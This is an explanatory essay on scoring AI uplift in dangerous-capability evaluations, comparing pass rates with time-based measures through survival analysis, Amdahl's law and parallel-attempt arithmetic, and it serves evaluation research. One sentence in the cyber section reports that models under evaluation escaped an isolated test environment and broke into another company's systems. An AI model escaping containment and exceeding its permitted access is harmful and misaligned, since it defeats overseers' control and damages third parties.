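# Measuring AI uplift as compressed time rather than new capability

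## What uplift is and how it is scored

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could help someone cause severe harm, or could cause it by itself. AI developers run these tests on their most capable models, usually before release and often during training. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early account of the practice, distinguished what a model can do from whether it is inclined to do harm. It proposed that developers test for both and use the results in decisions about training, release and security. Dangerous-capability evaluations test only what a model can do.

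Most of the testing covers three areas: help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that these are the dangers most often covered in the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. A safety framework is a policy that sets out which abilities would call for stronger safeguards and what those safeguards are. Some developers place AI research in a broader category, autonomy or loss of control, which also covers models that copy themselves onto other servers. The categories have changed little since. In November 2026 the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rated a model called Beam on biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence.

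Developers compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A model that crosses one may need better protection against theft, or tighter limits on what users can get from it. Nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds. Many of these thresholds are defined by how much further a person gets with the model than without it.

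Uplift is the change in what a person or group can do, or how fast they can do it, because they have an AI system rather than only the tools they had before. A model that recites a chemistry textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Researchers measure uplift mainly with randomised trials, in which some participants get the model and others get an alternative such as a search engine. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. They concede that "uplift" is a misnomer, since in some trials the AI did not help. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK's AI institute has used the word only for help to malicious actors, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next.

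Measured uplift depends on which tools the comparison group has. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues gave the example of trials of Copilot, an AI coding assistant, where programmers without it already had autocomplete. Some AI developers therefore fix the comparison at the tools of a particular year, while others use whatever is publicly available now. A fixed baseline becomes outdated, but a moving one can hide large cumulative gains, which another expert called the "boiling frog" problem. For example, if each year's model halves the time a job took with the previous year's model, every model scores only a twofold speed-up, even though after four years the job takes a sixteenth of its original time.

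### One repair, two scores

Suppose a small library's booking software has a fault that a novice can't repair and an expert can repair in ten hours. With an AI system, the novice may be able to repair it, or the expert may finish in one hour.

A pass/fail score records only whether someone completed the task within a set time limit. If the limit is longer than the ten hours the expert needs without AI, the score captures all of the novice's gain and none of the expert's, since she passes with or without AI. A speed-up, meaning time without AI divided by time with AI, captures the expert's gain, which is tenfold, but can't be calculated for the novice because he never finished without AI. He may have given up after thirty hours, and nobody knows how long he would have needed.

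Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, proposed a single number that covers both people, the harmful capability uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

An uplift ratio, U, of 1 means that AI did not change performance, which can be measured as accuracy, a quality score or items finished per minute. To estimate U, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether the person contributed anything or only passed on the model's answer. If people without AI score zero, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that warrants the closest scrutiny.

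In the library example, U is infinite for the novice on any of these measures. For the expert, U is 1 if the evaluator counts completed repairs and 10 if the evaluator counts repairs per hour. The ratio doesn't specify whether to score time, so the evaluator has to decide that before calculating U.

Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that because the ratio has no units, it allows comparison between studies that measure different things, which seems too generous. A percentage score stops at 100, so a person who scores 60 without AI cannot have a U above 1.67. They give a U of 5 or more as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety team, but on a percentage score only people who score 20 or below without AI can reach it. Speed has no such ceiling, so a cut-off of 5 would catch experts when the measure is speed but hardly ever when it is a percentage score.

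Evaluators have mostly used the capped kind of measure. Vaccaro and colleagues compiled a table of public evaluations with nine entries, and only one, an OpenAI study with 100 participants, lists time among its criteria. The largest ratio in the table, 2.5, comes from a task score for people who used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to draft plans to acquire bioweapons.

### Three quantities called time

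Worker time is the hours a person spends on a task, with or without AI. For the library's expert, it falls from 10 hours to 1. Elapsed time is the time from start to finish, including waiting. Suppose the repair also needs a 14-hour overnight test. The job then takes 24 hours of elapsed time without AI and 15 with it. The speed-up for the same repair is 10 in worker time and 1.6 in elapsed time, so a speed-up means very little unless it is clear which of the two was measured.

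Human task length is how long a skilled person takes to do a task without AI. Evaluators use it to measure difficulty, so for this repair it stays at ten hours however good the tools become. METR's time horizon for a model is the human task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

A model with a 50% time horizon of 10 hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but METR does not publish exact times because they vary so much with the provider and the set-up. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task,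 because many people could share them out.

A speed-up also can't be inferred directly from a time horizon. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explained that the conversion requires data on how long people spend prompting the model, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. If the library's expert needs six hours to confirm that the model's repair is sound, she has saved four hours at most, however quickly the model produced it. Human task length is also useful only to the extent that it tracks how difficult tasks are for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that this link was weak when METR tried the method on video understanding.

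### What an evaluation should score

Those who favor scoring new abilities argue that such abilities let more people do harm, whereas speeding up an expert does not. Far more people have taken a biology course than have run a virology laboratory, they reason, and as long as a weapon requires rare skill, few people will attempt to make one. Most large developers take this view in biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body whose members include those developers, describes an emerging consensus on one threshold, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. Cyber evaluators also use a version of this approach. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) treats capture-the-flag exercises, in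 which a model has to solve practical hacking problems, as evidence of whether it can create new or expert-level attacks.

A recent trial shows what this choice leaves out. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an Amazon model for uplift in planning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They acknowledge that a model may reduce the time a non-expert needs, as well as the skill. But they recruited only people with little training in the field, and they did not measure time. Expert graders scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. The trial confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. It could not have detected a reduction in a specialist's work from a year to a month, although this omission matters little on the view that uplift means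 new abilities.

Some security researchers doubt that speed is a new problem. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues that attacks moved at machine speed long before AI and that known defences stop even the fastest ones. Its author stopped WannaCry, a self-spreading ransomware worm that infected millions of systems in 2017. The argument is a good one about how fast an attack spreads, but it applies less to how long one takes to prepare, because people still had to find the flaw and write the worm.

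The case for scoring time is strongest for preparation. The argument is that most harms are already possible for someone, and speed decides how often they happen. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from a Google DeepMind team, distinguishes "capability uplift", which lets more actors launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases the scale and speed of attacks. It argues that the main danger is a drop in the resources an attack requires. Finding a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, can take an expert months, which has limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. If AI does part of the work, every attacker needs fewer resources. The paper proposes tracking this change as economists track inflation, with a basket of typical attacks. For each hard step, evaluators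 would measure the time to completion against a baseline without AI, the success rate, the expertise still needed, and how readily the AI can repeat the step on other targets.

In their own test in early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, and they judged that AI mainly added speed and scale. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, so that judgement no longer describes what the strongest models can do, though it may still describe most attacks. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the urgent problem is AI making existing methods faster, cheaper and more accessible.

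Scoring time has two difficulties. The first is that speed is easy to measure, which tempts researchers to use it as a proxy for something else. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that speed can improve while human skill does not. That would undermine a trial of education, but it matters less here because an attacker who keeps the model doesn't need the skill. The more serious difficulty is that defenders speed up too, so an attacker's speed-up is only part of an estimate of risk. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects that AI may let defenders work with greater speed, scale and consistency than people could alone.

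The third position is to score both saved time and new capability, because their effects multiply. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "volume uplift" as the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes with AI, divided by the same product without it. Ten groups that each make four attempts a year produce 40 attacks. Doubling the number of groups raises the total to 80, as does halving the time per attempt if working hours were the limiting factor. Doing both raises it to 160. An evaluator who measures only one change will report that attacks have doubled when they have quadrupled. The formula counts attempts rather than damage, and newly enabled novices may fail more often than veterans, so it is a reason to measure both changes but not a complete estimate of harm.

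CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reaches the same position through its definitions. It defines a dangerous capability as one that materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The capability is significantly dangerous if it lets more people do the harm or substantially increases the speed, scale, reliability or concealment with which they can do it. Evaluators should therefore report how a model changes speed, scale, reliability, concealment and required expertise. Expertise corresponds to new abilities and speed to time. Scale and reliability affect both, since an attacker whose attempts work twice as often needs half as many. Concealment corresponds to neither, so a model that only made an attack harder to notice would look harmless if evaluators measured just pass/fail success and time taken.

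CSIS also describes an actor climbing a ladder towards a gate. The rungs are expertise, money, materials and access, and the gate is the point at which the harm becomes feasible. AI adds missing rungs. This works well for the novice in the library, but it has no natural way to show that the expert, who could already reach the gate without AI, now reaches it in a tenth of the time.

How much each score matters probably differs by area. METR describes the three common dangers in different terms: AI could enable people to develop biological weapons, automate or enhance cyberattacks, and accelerate AI development. AI companies can do AI research without a model's help, so testing only whether the work is possible would miss most of what matters. In biology, few people are capable of dangerous work and each additional one is alarming, but a yes-or-no score still loses information. *Measuring skill-based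 uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for taking several measurements at key points along a laboratory protocol instead of treating uplift as a single binary inference. These measurements would show where a model helped as well as whether it did.

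## How a time score and a pass/fail score relate

An evaluator who records when each attempt succeeds can calculate both a time score and a pass/fail score. Let F(t) be the share of attempts that have succeeded within t hours. The pass rate is the value of F at the time limit, so an evaluator who allows eight hours and reports only the pass rate gives F(8) and leaves out the rest of the curve. Medical researchers do the same when they record only whether a patient recovered within 28 days. Beyersmann, Friede and Schmoor point out in *Design aspects of COVID-19 treatment trials* (2021) that two treatments can have similar recovery rates on day 28 even though patients recover sooner on one.

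On a graph of F against time, an AI system that helps moves the curve up and to the left. The pass/fail gain is the vertical gap between the two curves at the time limit. The speed-up is a horizontal comparison: how many times longer people without AI need to reach the same pass rate. If AI makes everyone k times as fast, then

F_AI(t) = F(kt)

and a person with AI has the same chance of succeeding in 8 hours as a person without it has in 8k hours.

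Suppose that success times are exponential, which means that the chance of finishing in the next hour is the same however long someone has already worked. The mean is 40 hours without AI and 10 hours with it:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/40)

F_AI(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10)

The speed-up is fourfold at every point on the curve, but the pass/fail gain depends on the time limit. With a 1-hour limit, 2% of people succeed without AI and 10% with it. At 8 hours the figures are 18% and 55%, and at 80 hours they are 86% and almost 100%. The gain peaks at 47 percentage points with a limit of about 18.5 hours. An evaluator who set the limit at 1 hour or 80 hours would report a much smaller effect from the same AI.

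This isn't a problem if the harm has its own deadline. If a company replaces its passwords every eight hours, the danger of a password-cracking tool depends on how many attackers finish within eight hours, which F(8) measures directly. Most evaluations have no such deadline, and their time limits come from the budget or from how long participants will stay.

### Unfinished attempts

A time limit also makes speed harder to measure. In the example, 82% of people without AI are still working when an eight-hour trial ends. We know only that their success times exceed eight hours, and statisticians call such times censored.

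Averaging the times of only those who finished can understate the speed-up. In the example, people who finish within 8 hours take 3.9 hours on average without AI and 3.5 hours with it, a speed-up of only 1.1 when the true figure is 4. Because of the limit, every finisher in either group took less than 8 hours. AI also lets slower people finish who would otherwise have run out of time, and their long times raise the AI group's average.

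Averaging only the finishers' times can even make AI appear to slow people down when it helps them. Suppose one expert finishes in 2 hours without AI and four novices don't finish at all. With AI, the expert takes 1 hour and the novices take 7 hours each. Everyone is better off, yet the average time of finishers has risen from 2 hours to 5.8. Published speed-ups often include only finishers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports speed-ups of this kind from its hacking trial, 2.2 for novices and 1.4 for technical participants.

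Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with censored times. Medical researchers use it mostly to study deaths, so a "survivor" in an uplift trial is someone who hasn't succeeded yet. Its basic tool is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates F from finished and unfinished attempts together. Imagine that five people attempt a task in an eight-hour trial. One succeeds after 2 hours, one goes home ill after 3, one succeeds after 5, and two are still working at the end. At hour 2, one person in five succeeds, which leaves 4/5 unfinished. At hour 5, one of the three people still working succeeds, which leaves 2/3 of that group. The estimated share unfinished after eight hours is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%, so F(8) is 47%. Counting the sick participant as a failure would have given 40%, and leaving her out would have given 50%. In general,

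F(t) = 1 − ∏ (1 − d/n)

where the product runs over every success time up to t, n is the number of people still working just before it, and d is the number who succeed at it.

The method assumes that people who leave early would have done as well as those who stayed. That is reasonable for someone who goes home ill but not for someone who gives up because he is stuck. Beyersmann and colleagues describe a COVID-19 study with the same flaw. The study censored patients when they died, which treated them as if they could still recover, and estimated that 84% of patients would improve within 28 days. In fact, 36 of the 53 patients (68%) did. The remedy is to give anyone who can no longer succeed an infinite success time and keep them in the denominator until the time limit. If the participant who left at hour 3 had quit because he was stuck, this would lower the estimate of F(8) from 47% to 40%.

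Dividing a group's total hours by its number of successes can measure how fast people work even when some never finish. In the eight-hour trial, about 18 out of 100 people without AI succeed, and the 100 work about 725 hours in total, including the hours of those who fail. That is one success per 40 hours. A hundred people with AI produce about 55 successes in 551 hours, or one per 10 hours. This is the same fourfold speed-up, even though most of the people without AI never finished.

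This calculation is a simple form of the hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which people succeed at a given moment among those still working, and the hazard ratio divides the hazard with AI by the hazard without it. This ratio equals the speed-up when completion times are exponentially distributed, but usually not in real trials, because people differ in skill. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, show that a hazard ratio can change over time even when a treatment has the same effect on every patient, because the most susceptible patients leave the comparison first.

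The hazard ratio can drift a lot over time. Suppose half the participants need 10 hours on average without AI, half need 100, and AI makes all of them four times as fast. The hazard ratio starts at 4. By hour 10, nearly all the skilled participants with AI have finished, while many skilled participants without it are still working, so the ratio now compares mostly weak participants with AI to a mixed group without it. It has fallen to 1.4, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the AI helps only at the beginning.

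*Restricted mean survival time* (Royston and Parmar, 2013) recommends a different summary, the restricted mean, which is the average of each person's time up to a chosen limit, with anyone unfinished counted at the limit. It equals the area under the curve 1 − F(t) from zero to the limit and requires no assumption about the shape of F. An ordinary mean cannot be calculated when some times are censored. In the worked example, the restricted means at 8 hours are 7.3 hours without AI and 5.5 with it, a ratio of only 1.3. The table compares the results of each method when the true speed-up is 4.

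| Time limit | Finishers only | Ratio of restricted means | Ratio of successes per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 8 hours | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 80 hours | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4 |

The last column is correct at every time limit only because the times are exponentially distributed. Restricted means are safer but understate the speed-up when the limit is short. Hazard ratios tend to give larger effects than restricted means in medicine too. *Assessment of proportional hazard assumption in aggregate data*, a review of clinical trials, compared the two measures in nine trials, and the hazard ratio consistently indicated the larger effect. In one trial, the hazard ratio implied a 52% reduction and the restricted means implied 33%.

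Completion times can show a statistically significant effect of AI assistance when pass rates do not. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks, with or without AI models. On cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The restricted mean time to success over 53 days was 33.3 days with AI and 39.3 without, a significant difference (P = 0.02). The median times were 31 and 45 days. The size of the speed-up therefore depends on the measure used, at 1.2 times by restricted means and 1.5 times by medians.

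The result is only suggestive, because Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in restricted means on any other task, and one positive result among several could be luck. Participants also worked on more than one task at once, so the days reflect progress through their whole workload. On the harder tasks, too few people succeeded for F to reach 50%, so there is no median.

### From never to sometimes

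The calculations so far assume that everyone would succeed eventually. Many people wouldn't, however long they had. Let p be the share who would ever succeed without AI and G(t) the share of those people who have done so by time t. Then

F(t) = p × G(t)

and F levels off at p instead of climbing to 100%. Medical statisticians call this a mixture cure model, because it was designed for diseases from which some patients recover for good and never relapse. *An Accelerated Failure Time Cure Model with Shifted Gamma Frailty* describes a version in which a speed-up applies only to the people who would eventually have the event, while a separate part of the model covers whether they would have it at all.

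If nobody in a group could succeed without AI, then p is zero and F(t) is zero at every t. F(kt) is also zero for any k, so if some of them succeed with AI, no finite speed-up can describe the change. The same is true at higher pass rates. If 20% of people would ever succeed without AI and 60% do with it, no amount of extra time would raise the pass rate without AI to 60%.

A restricted mean still gives a finite number here, but that number depends more on the time limit than on the AI. Suppose no novice ever succeeds without AI and all of them succeed with it, in 10 hours on average. The ratio of restricted means is 8 with a limit of 80 hours and 80 with a limit of 800 hours. The evaluator can make the ratio as large as she likes by raising the limit, because the novices without AI never finish.

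This is the strongest case for keeping pass/fail scores. If the main fear is that AI will create new attackers, then p matters most, and a pass rate with a generous time limit comes closest to measuring it. A pass rate with a short limit measures p poorly. The 18% and 55% pass rates at eight hours could come from the fourfold speed-up in the worked example, or equally from an AI that made nobody faster but raised the share of people who could ever succeed from 23% to 69%, if those who succeed take 5 hours on average with or without the AI. Extending the trial to 80 hours would distinguish the two explanations, since the pass rates would be 86% and almost 100% under the speed-up but still 23% and 69% if the AI had only raised the share who could succeed.

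Even a long trial can't prove that someone would never succeed. *survextrap*, a paper on software for extending survival curves beyond the data, notes that a curve can level off because some people have no chance of the event or because everyone's chance fades towards zero, and that the two can't be told apart in practice. The paper is about patients, but the same applies to a novice who is still stuck after 80 hours, who may be incapable of the task or may need 800 hours. This often makes no difference to a risk assessment, because few attackers would persist for 800 hours. But whether a result counts as "new capability" then depends partly on how long the evaluator thinks attackers would persist.

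For AI agents working alone, repeated runs help resolve a similar ambiguity. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent's chance of failing is constant for each minute that the task would take a human. Later analyses appeared to show that the chance falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the success curves can't support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, produces the same curve. Suppose an agent is run twice on each task and succeeds half the time overall. Both runs succeed on 50% of tasks if the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, but on only 25% if every task is a coin flip. This method is hard to use in trials with people, since nobody can attempt a task afresh after solving it.

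Intensive-care researchers use a single score that covers both speed and eventual success. A patient who comes off a ventilator on day 10 of a 28-day trial scores 18 ventilator-free days, and a patient who dies on the ventilator or is still on it at day 28 scores zero. According to *Alternative approaches to analyzing ventilator-free days, mortality and duration of ventilation*, a main reason for using the score is that it detects treatment effects more readily than a yes-or-no outcome does. An uplift trial could likewise score the hours left when a participant succeeds. In the worked example with an eight-hour limit, the average would be 0.7 hours without AI and 2.5 with it.

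But such a score mixes the two effects. An average of two hours left could mean that everyone finishes at hour 6, or that a quarter of people finish almost at once and the rest never do. A safety team would respond very differently to those two results. Publishing the whole curve with and without AI is better, and it fits Dumas and Stensrud's advice to compare the share of people who have had the event at stated times.

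### Time saved and defects let through

F(t) also depends on someone knowing when an attempt has succeeded. In a trial, a grader decides this, but in ordinary work people hand over what they believe is finished, and the errors come to light later. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of two analysts who use AI to write a financial brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in 6 minutes without checking it, which gives a better time score even though the brief is wrong.

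Lijo therefore proposes to report two numbers. Time saved is

τ = 1 − (mean time with AI ÷ mean time without AI)

and excess defects are

δ = share of finished work with a defect, with AI − the same share without AI

where an independent auditor looks for defects in both groups without knowing which is which. A τ of 0.75 is a speed-up of 4. If the AI saves time and adds no defects, or costs time and removes none, the verdict is clear. Otherwise somebody has to decide how many minutes a defect is worth. Lijo leaves that to the reader and reports the break-even defect cost, which is the minutes saved per task divided by the excess defects per task. An AI that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks breaks even at 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600 minutes. It is worth using if a defect costs less than ten hours to put right.

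The break-even point can be low. Lijo applies the measure to an experiment in which management consultants worked on a problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% were right. Those with GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. The AI saved 11.5 minutes but led to 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so it was worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer was worth less than about 47 minutes.

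The same calculation applies to attackers, though the consequences of errors differ from those for consultants. A criminal who sends a thousand fraudulent emails loses almost nothing when one is badly written, so nearly all of his time saving is real. Someone following a laboratory protocol may not notice a defect until an experiment fails weeks later. An evaluator who stops the clock when a participant submits a plan would credit both the criminal and the laboratory worker with the full saving.

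Lijo also gives a theoretical reason why pass/fail scores may miss improvements in AI. In his model, a worker checks an AI's draft until another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average. When the AI makes fewer errors, she reaches that point sooner, but the chance that an error remains is the same. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to fix, and wastes 600 minutes if nobody finds it. Then about 0.85% of finished work contains an error whether the AI is wrong 30% of the time or 3%, but the better AI saves 11.5 minutes of checking per task. A pass/fail score for the finished work would be the same for both AIs, so only the time score would show the improvement.

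The result holds only if workers know the AI's error rate and check in this gradual way. In Lijo's own test, which used AI reviewers rather than people, 96% of reviews at known error rates checked either everything or nothing. When the true error rate was 30%, reviewers who knew it caught every error. Of the 40 reviewers he told the rate was 3%, 29 checked nothing, and wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the briefs, yet this group would have had better time scores.

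### Which average to report

Most studies time several tasks and then report one speed-up. How they average the times can decide whether AI appears to help. Suppose one task takes 1 hour without AI and 2 hours with it, and another takes 10 hours without AI and 5 with it. Dividing the time with AI by the time without it gives ratios of 2 and 0.5. Their mean is 1.25, so AI appears to make work take 25% longer. But if the hours are added up first, the total falls from 11 to 7, so AI appears to save 36% of the time.

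The two averages disagree because the ratio of means weights each task by its length, whereas the mean of ratios counts a one-hour task as much as a ten-hour task. If AI slows down many short tasks and speeds up a few long ones, one average can show a slowdown while the other shows a speedup. A study that analyses the logarithm of time estimates a third average, the geometric mean. For these two tasks it is exactly 1, meaning no effect. Lijo constructs a larger example in which AI adds 21% to the time by the mean of ratios and 10.5% by the geometric mean, but saves 10% by the ratio of means.

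Another flaw in the mean of ratios is that it depends on which time is the numerator. Dividing the time with AI by the time without it gives 2 and 0.5 for the two tasks, and dividing the other way gives 0.5 and 2. Both means are 1.25, so the same data can show AI making people 25% slower or 25% faster. The mean of ratios is also hard to estimate from most trials, because each participant does a task either with AI or without it, not both.

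The choice of average and the weight given to each task affect the reported change in time. Lijo's re-analysis of a trial with software developers gives a slowdown of 19% by the geometric mean and 24% by the ratio of means. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) weighted its three tasks equally because the longest one dominated the total. It reported a saving of 20%, although the savings on the second and third tasks were 27% and 32%.

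Lijo recommends the ratio of means because managers want to know how many hours they have saved. It also suits an attack that requires every step, since the attacker's total time is the sum of all the steps. It is less suitable when the attacker can choose among targets, because he will pick the tasks that AI speeds up most, and an average over all tasks will underestimate his gain.

### The part that can't be shortened

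Even the right average of task speed-ups can mislead if the tasks are only part of a job. Suppose that a job takes time T, that a fraction f of it can't be shortened, and that AI makes the rest s times as fast. The new time is

fT + (1 − f)T/s

and dividing T by this gives

speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/s)

As s grows, the second term approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/f. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show the limits of running programs on many processors. If half of a job can't be shortened, no AI can make the whole job more than twice as fast.

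A 40-week project might include 30 weeks of waiting, such as for deliveries or for cells to grow. If AI makes the other 10 weeks of work ten times faster, they shrink to 1 week, and the project takes 31 weeks. The speed-up is 10 in worker time but only about 1.3 in elapsed time. The nine weeks of saved labour are still useful, especially to a group that can run several projects at once. Even if AI did the work instantly, the project would still take 30 weeks.

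Time spent checking can limit the speed-up just as waiting does. Lijo applies the law to GDPval, a set of professional tasks on which OpenAI compared its models with human experts. OpenAI announced that the models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than the experts, who take 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 produces a draft in about 4.5 minutes, but an expert then needs 109 minutes to review it, so the speed-up can't exceed 404 ÷ 113.5, or 3.6, even if every draft is perfect. An instant draft would raise that limit only to 3.7. If the expert has to redo every draft that isn't better than her own work, the speed-up falls to 1.1.

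Even a small maximum speed-up can produce a large gain in the pass rate, depending on the deadline. If the 40-week project always takes exactly 40 weeks without AI and 31 with it, the speed-up is only 1.3, but AI raises the pass rate from 0% to 100% when the deadline is 35 weeks. When the deadline is a year, the pass rate is 100% with or without AI.

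## Parallel copies, token budgets and elapsed time

The calculations so far cover one worker doing one job. Anyone with access to a model can run many copies of it at once, which shortens elapsed time without making any copy faster. The copies can all attempt the same task, so that only one has to succeed, or they can divide up a large task or a list of targets.

### Many attempts at one task

Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability p. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

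1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 5% and N = 50, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. If an attempt takes an hour, a single copy that keeps trying needs 20 hours on average, whereas fifty copies running in parallel will probably succeed within one. At $2 an attempt, however, the fifty copies cost $100 even if one attempt would have been enough, while the single copy costs $40 on average.

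A 5% success rate on a benchmark doesn't justify this calculation, however, because it is an average over tasks. Half the tasks may be impossible for the model, with p = 10% on the rest. Fifty attempts at each task would then solve

0.5 × (1 − 0.9^50) ≈ 50%

of them, and a million attempts would solve no more. An evaluator who ran each task once would see a success rate of about 5% in both cases.

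On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Running more copies could therefore raise its success rate from about half to two thirds. The gain might be larger, because METR runs each task only six times, and an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task would fail all six runs more than half the time.

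Older results show the same unevenness at a much larger scale. In a July review of ways to measure AI agents, METR (2026) cited figures for AlphaCode, an early programming model. AlphaCode solved almost no problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. If every problem had been equally hard, a model that solved 15% with 1,000 tries would have solved nearly all of them with a million.

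Repeated attempts are also useful only if the user can tell which one worked. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit has opened a system. Fifty candidate laboratory protocols are much less useful, since testing each one may take weeks. The same review cites a finding that, without an automatic check, common methods of choosing among answers stop improving after several hundred attempts.

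### Lists of targets

METR's time horizon deliberately excludes the gain from dividing a list of separate items among parallel copies. METR treats searching ten million words, or solving a thousand one-hour maths problems, as a short task done many times. It regards a task like debugging a complex system as long, because each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

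This rule is sensible for measuring difficulty, but it leaves the work that copies speed up most out of a time horizon. Suppose an attacker wants to try a one-hour break-in on each of 1,000 companies. One person working 40 hours a week needs 25 weeks, while a thousand copies of a model that works at the same pace need an hour. Going from one copy to a thousand cuts the elapsed time a thousandfold but doesn't change the model's horizon. The omission matters for any harm that consists of many small jobs, including the mass attacks by agents already in the records.

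An attacker with a list of targets also doesn't need a high success rate. At 5% per target, 1,000 attempts produce 50 victims on average. That average is the same whether every company is equally vulnerable or half of them are impossible to break into. For repeated attempts at a single target, the chance of success was 92% in the first case and 50% in the second.

### Capability as a curve over computing effort

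The value of p depends on how long each copy may work. Evaluators usually limit this with a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write on one attempt, counted in words or pieces of words. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied how much the limit matters by running agents at a range of budgets on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare, and plotting success against tokens.

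In most of these areas, performance kept rising with the token budget. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some required as many as 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. On a healthcare benchmark, however, every model plateaued within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

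Tasks that take humans longer also require more tokens. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the human time with the fewest tokens any agent needed to succeed. The relationship was roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so doubling the human time multiplied the tokens by 1.6 to 2. With a fixed token budget, agents therefore run out on the longest tasks first. In one simulated network attack, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

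These failures are censored, like the timings of participants who run out of hours, and they can change a headline number substantially. For current frontier models, raising the Institute's old cap of 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the estimated 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14.

Testing at a single token budget can also hide differences between models. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so two models that perform similarly at a low budget may perform very differently at a high one. In another AISI paper, quoted in METR's review, McFadyen and colleagues attribute the gains between model generations mainly to solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less to using fewer tokens.

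The same token budget can take very different amounts of time, depending on how many copies run in parallel. If an agent uses a million tokens an hour, one run of 50 million takes about two days, while twenty simultaneous runs of 2.5 million take two and a half hours. But only the long run can keep correcting its mistakes and building on its own work over all 50 million tokens.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, worked out when it is better for an agent to start again. They compared an agent's best solutions at different budgets using Elo ratings, which rank chess players by who beats whom. Repeated independent attempts were the standard for comparison. If eleven attempts are equally likely to be the best, and ten are put in one group and one in another, the larger group has the best attempt ten times out of eleven. Those are odds of 10 to 1, which equal 400 Elo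 points, so using ten times as much computing on fresh attempts always adds 400 points.

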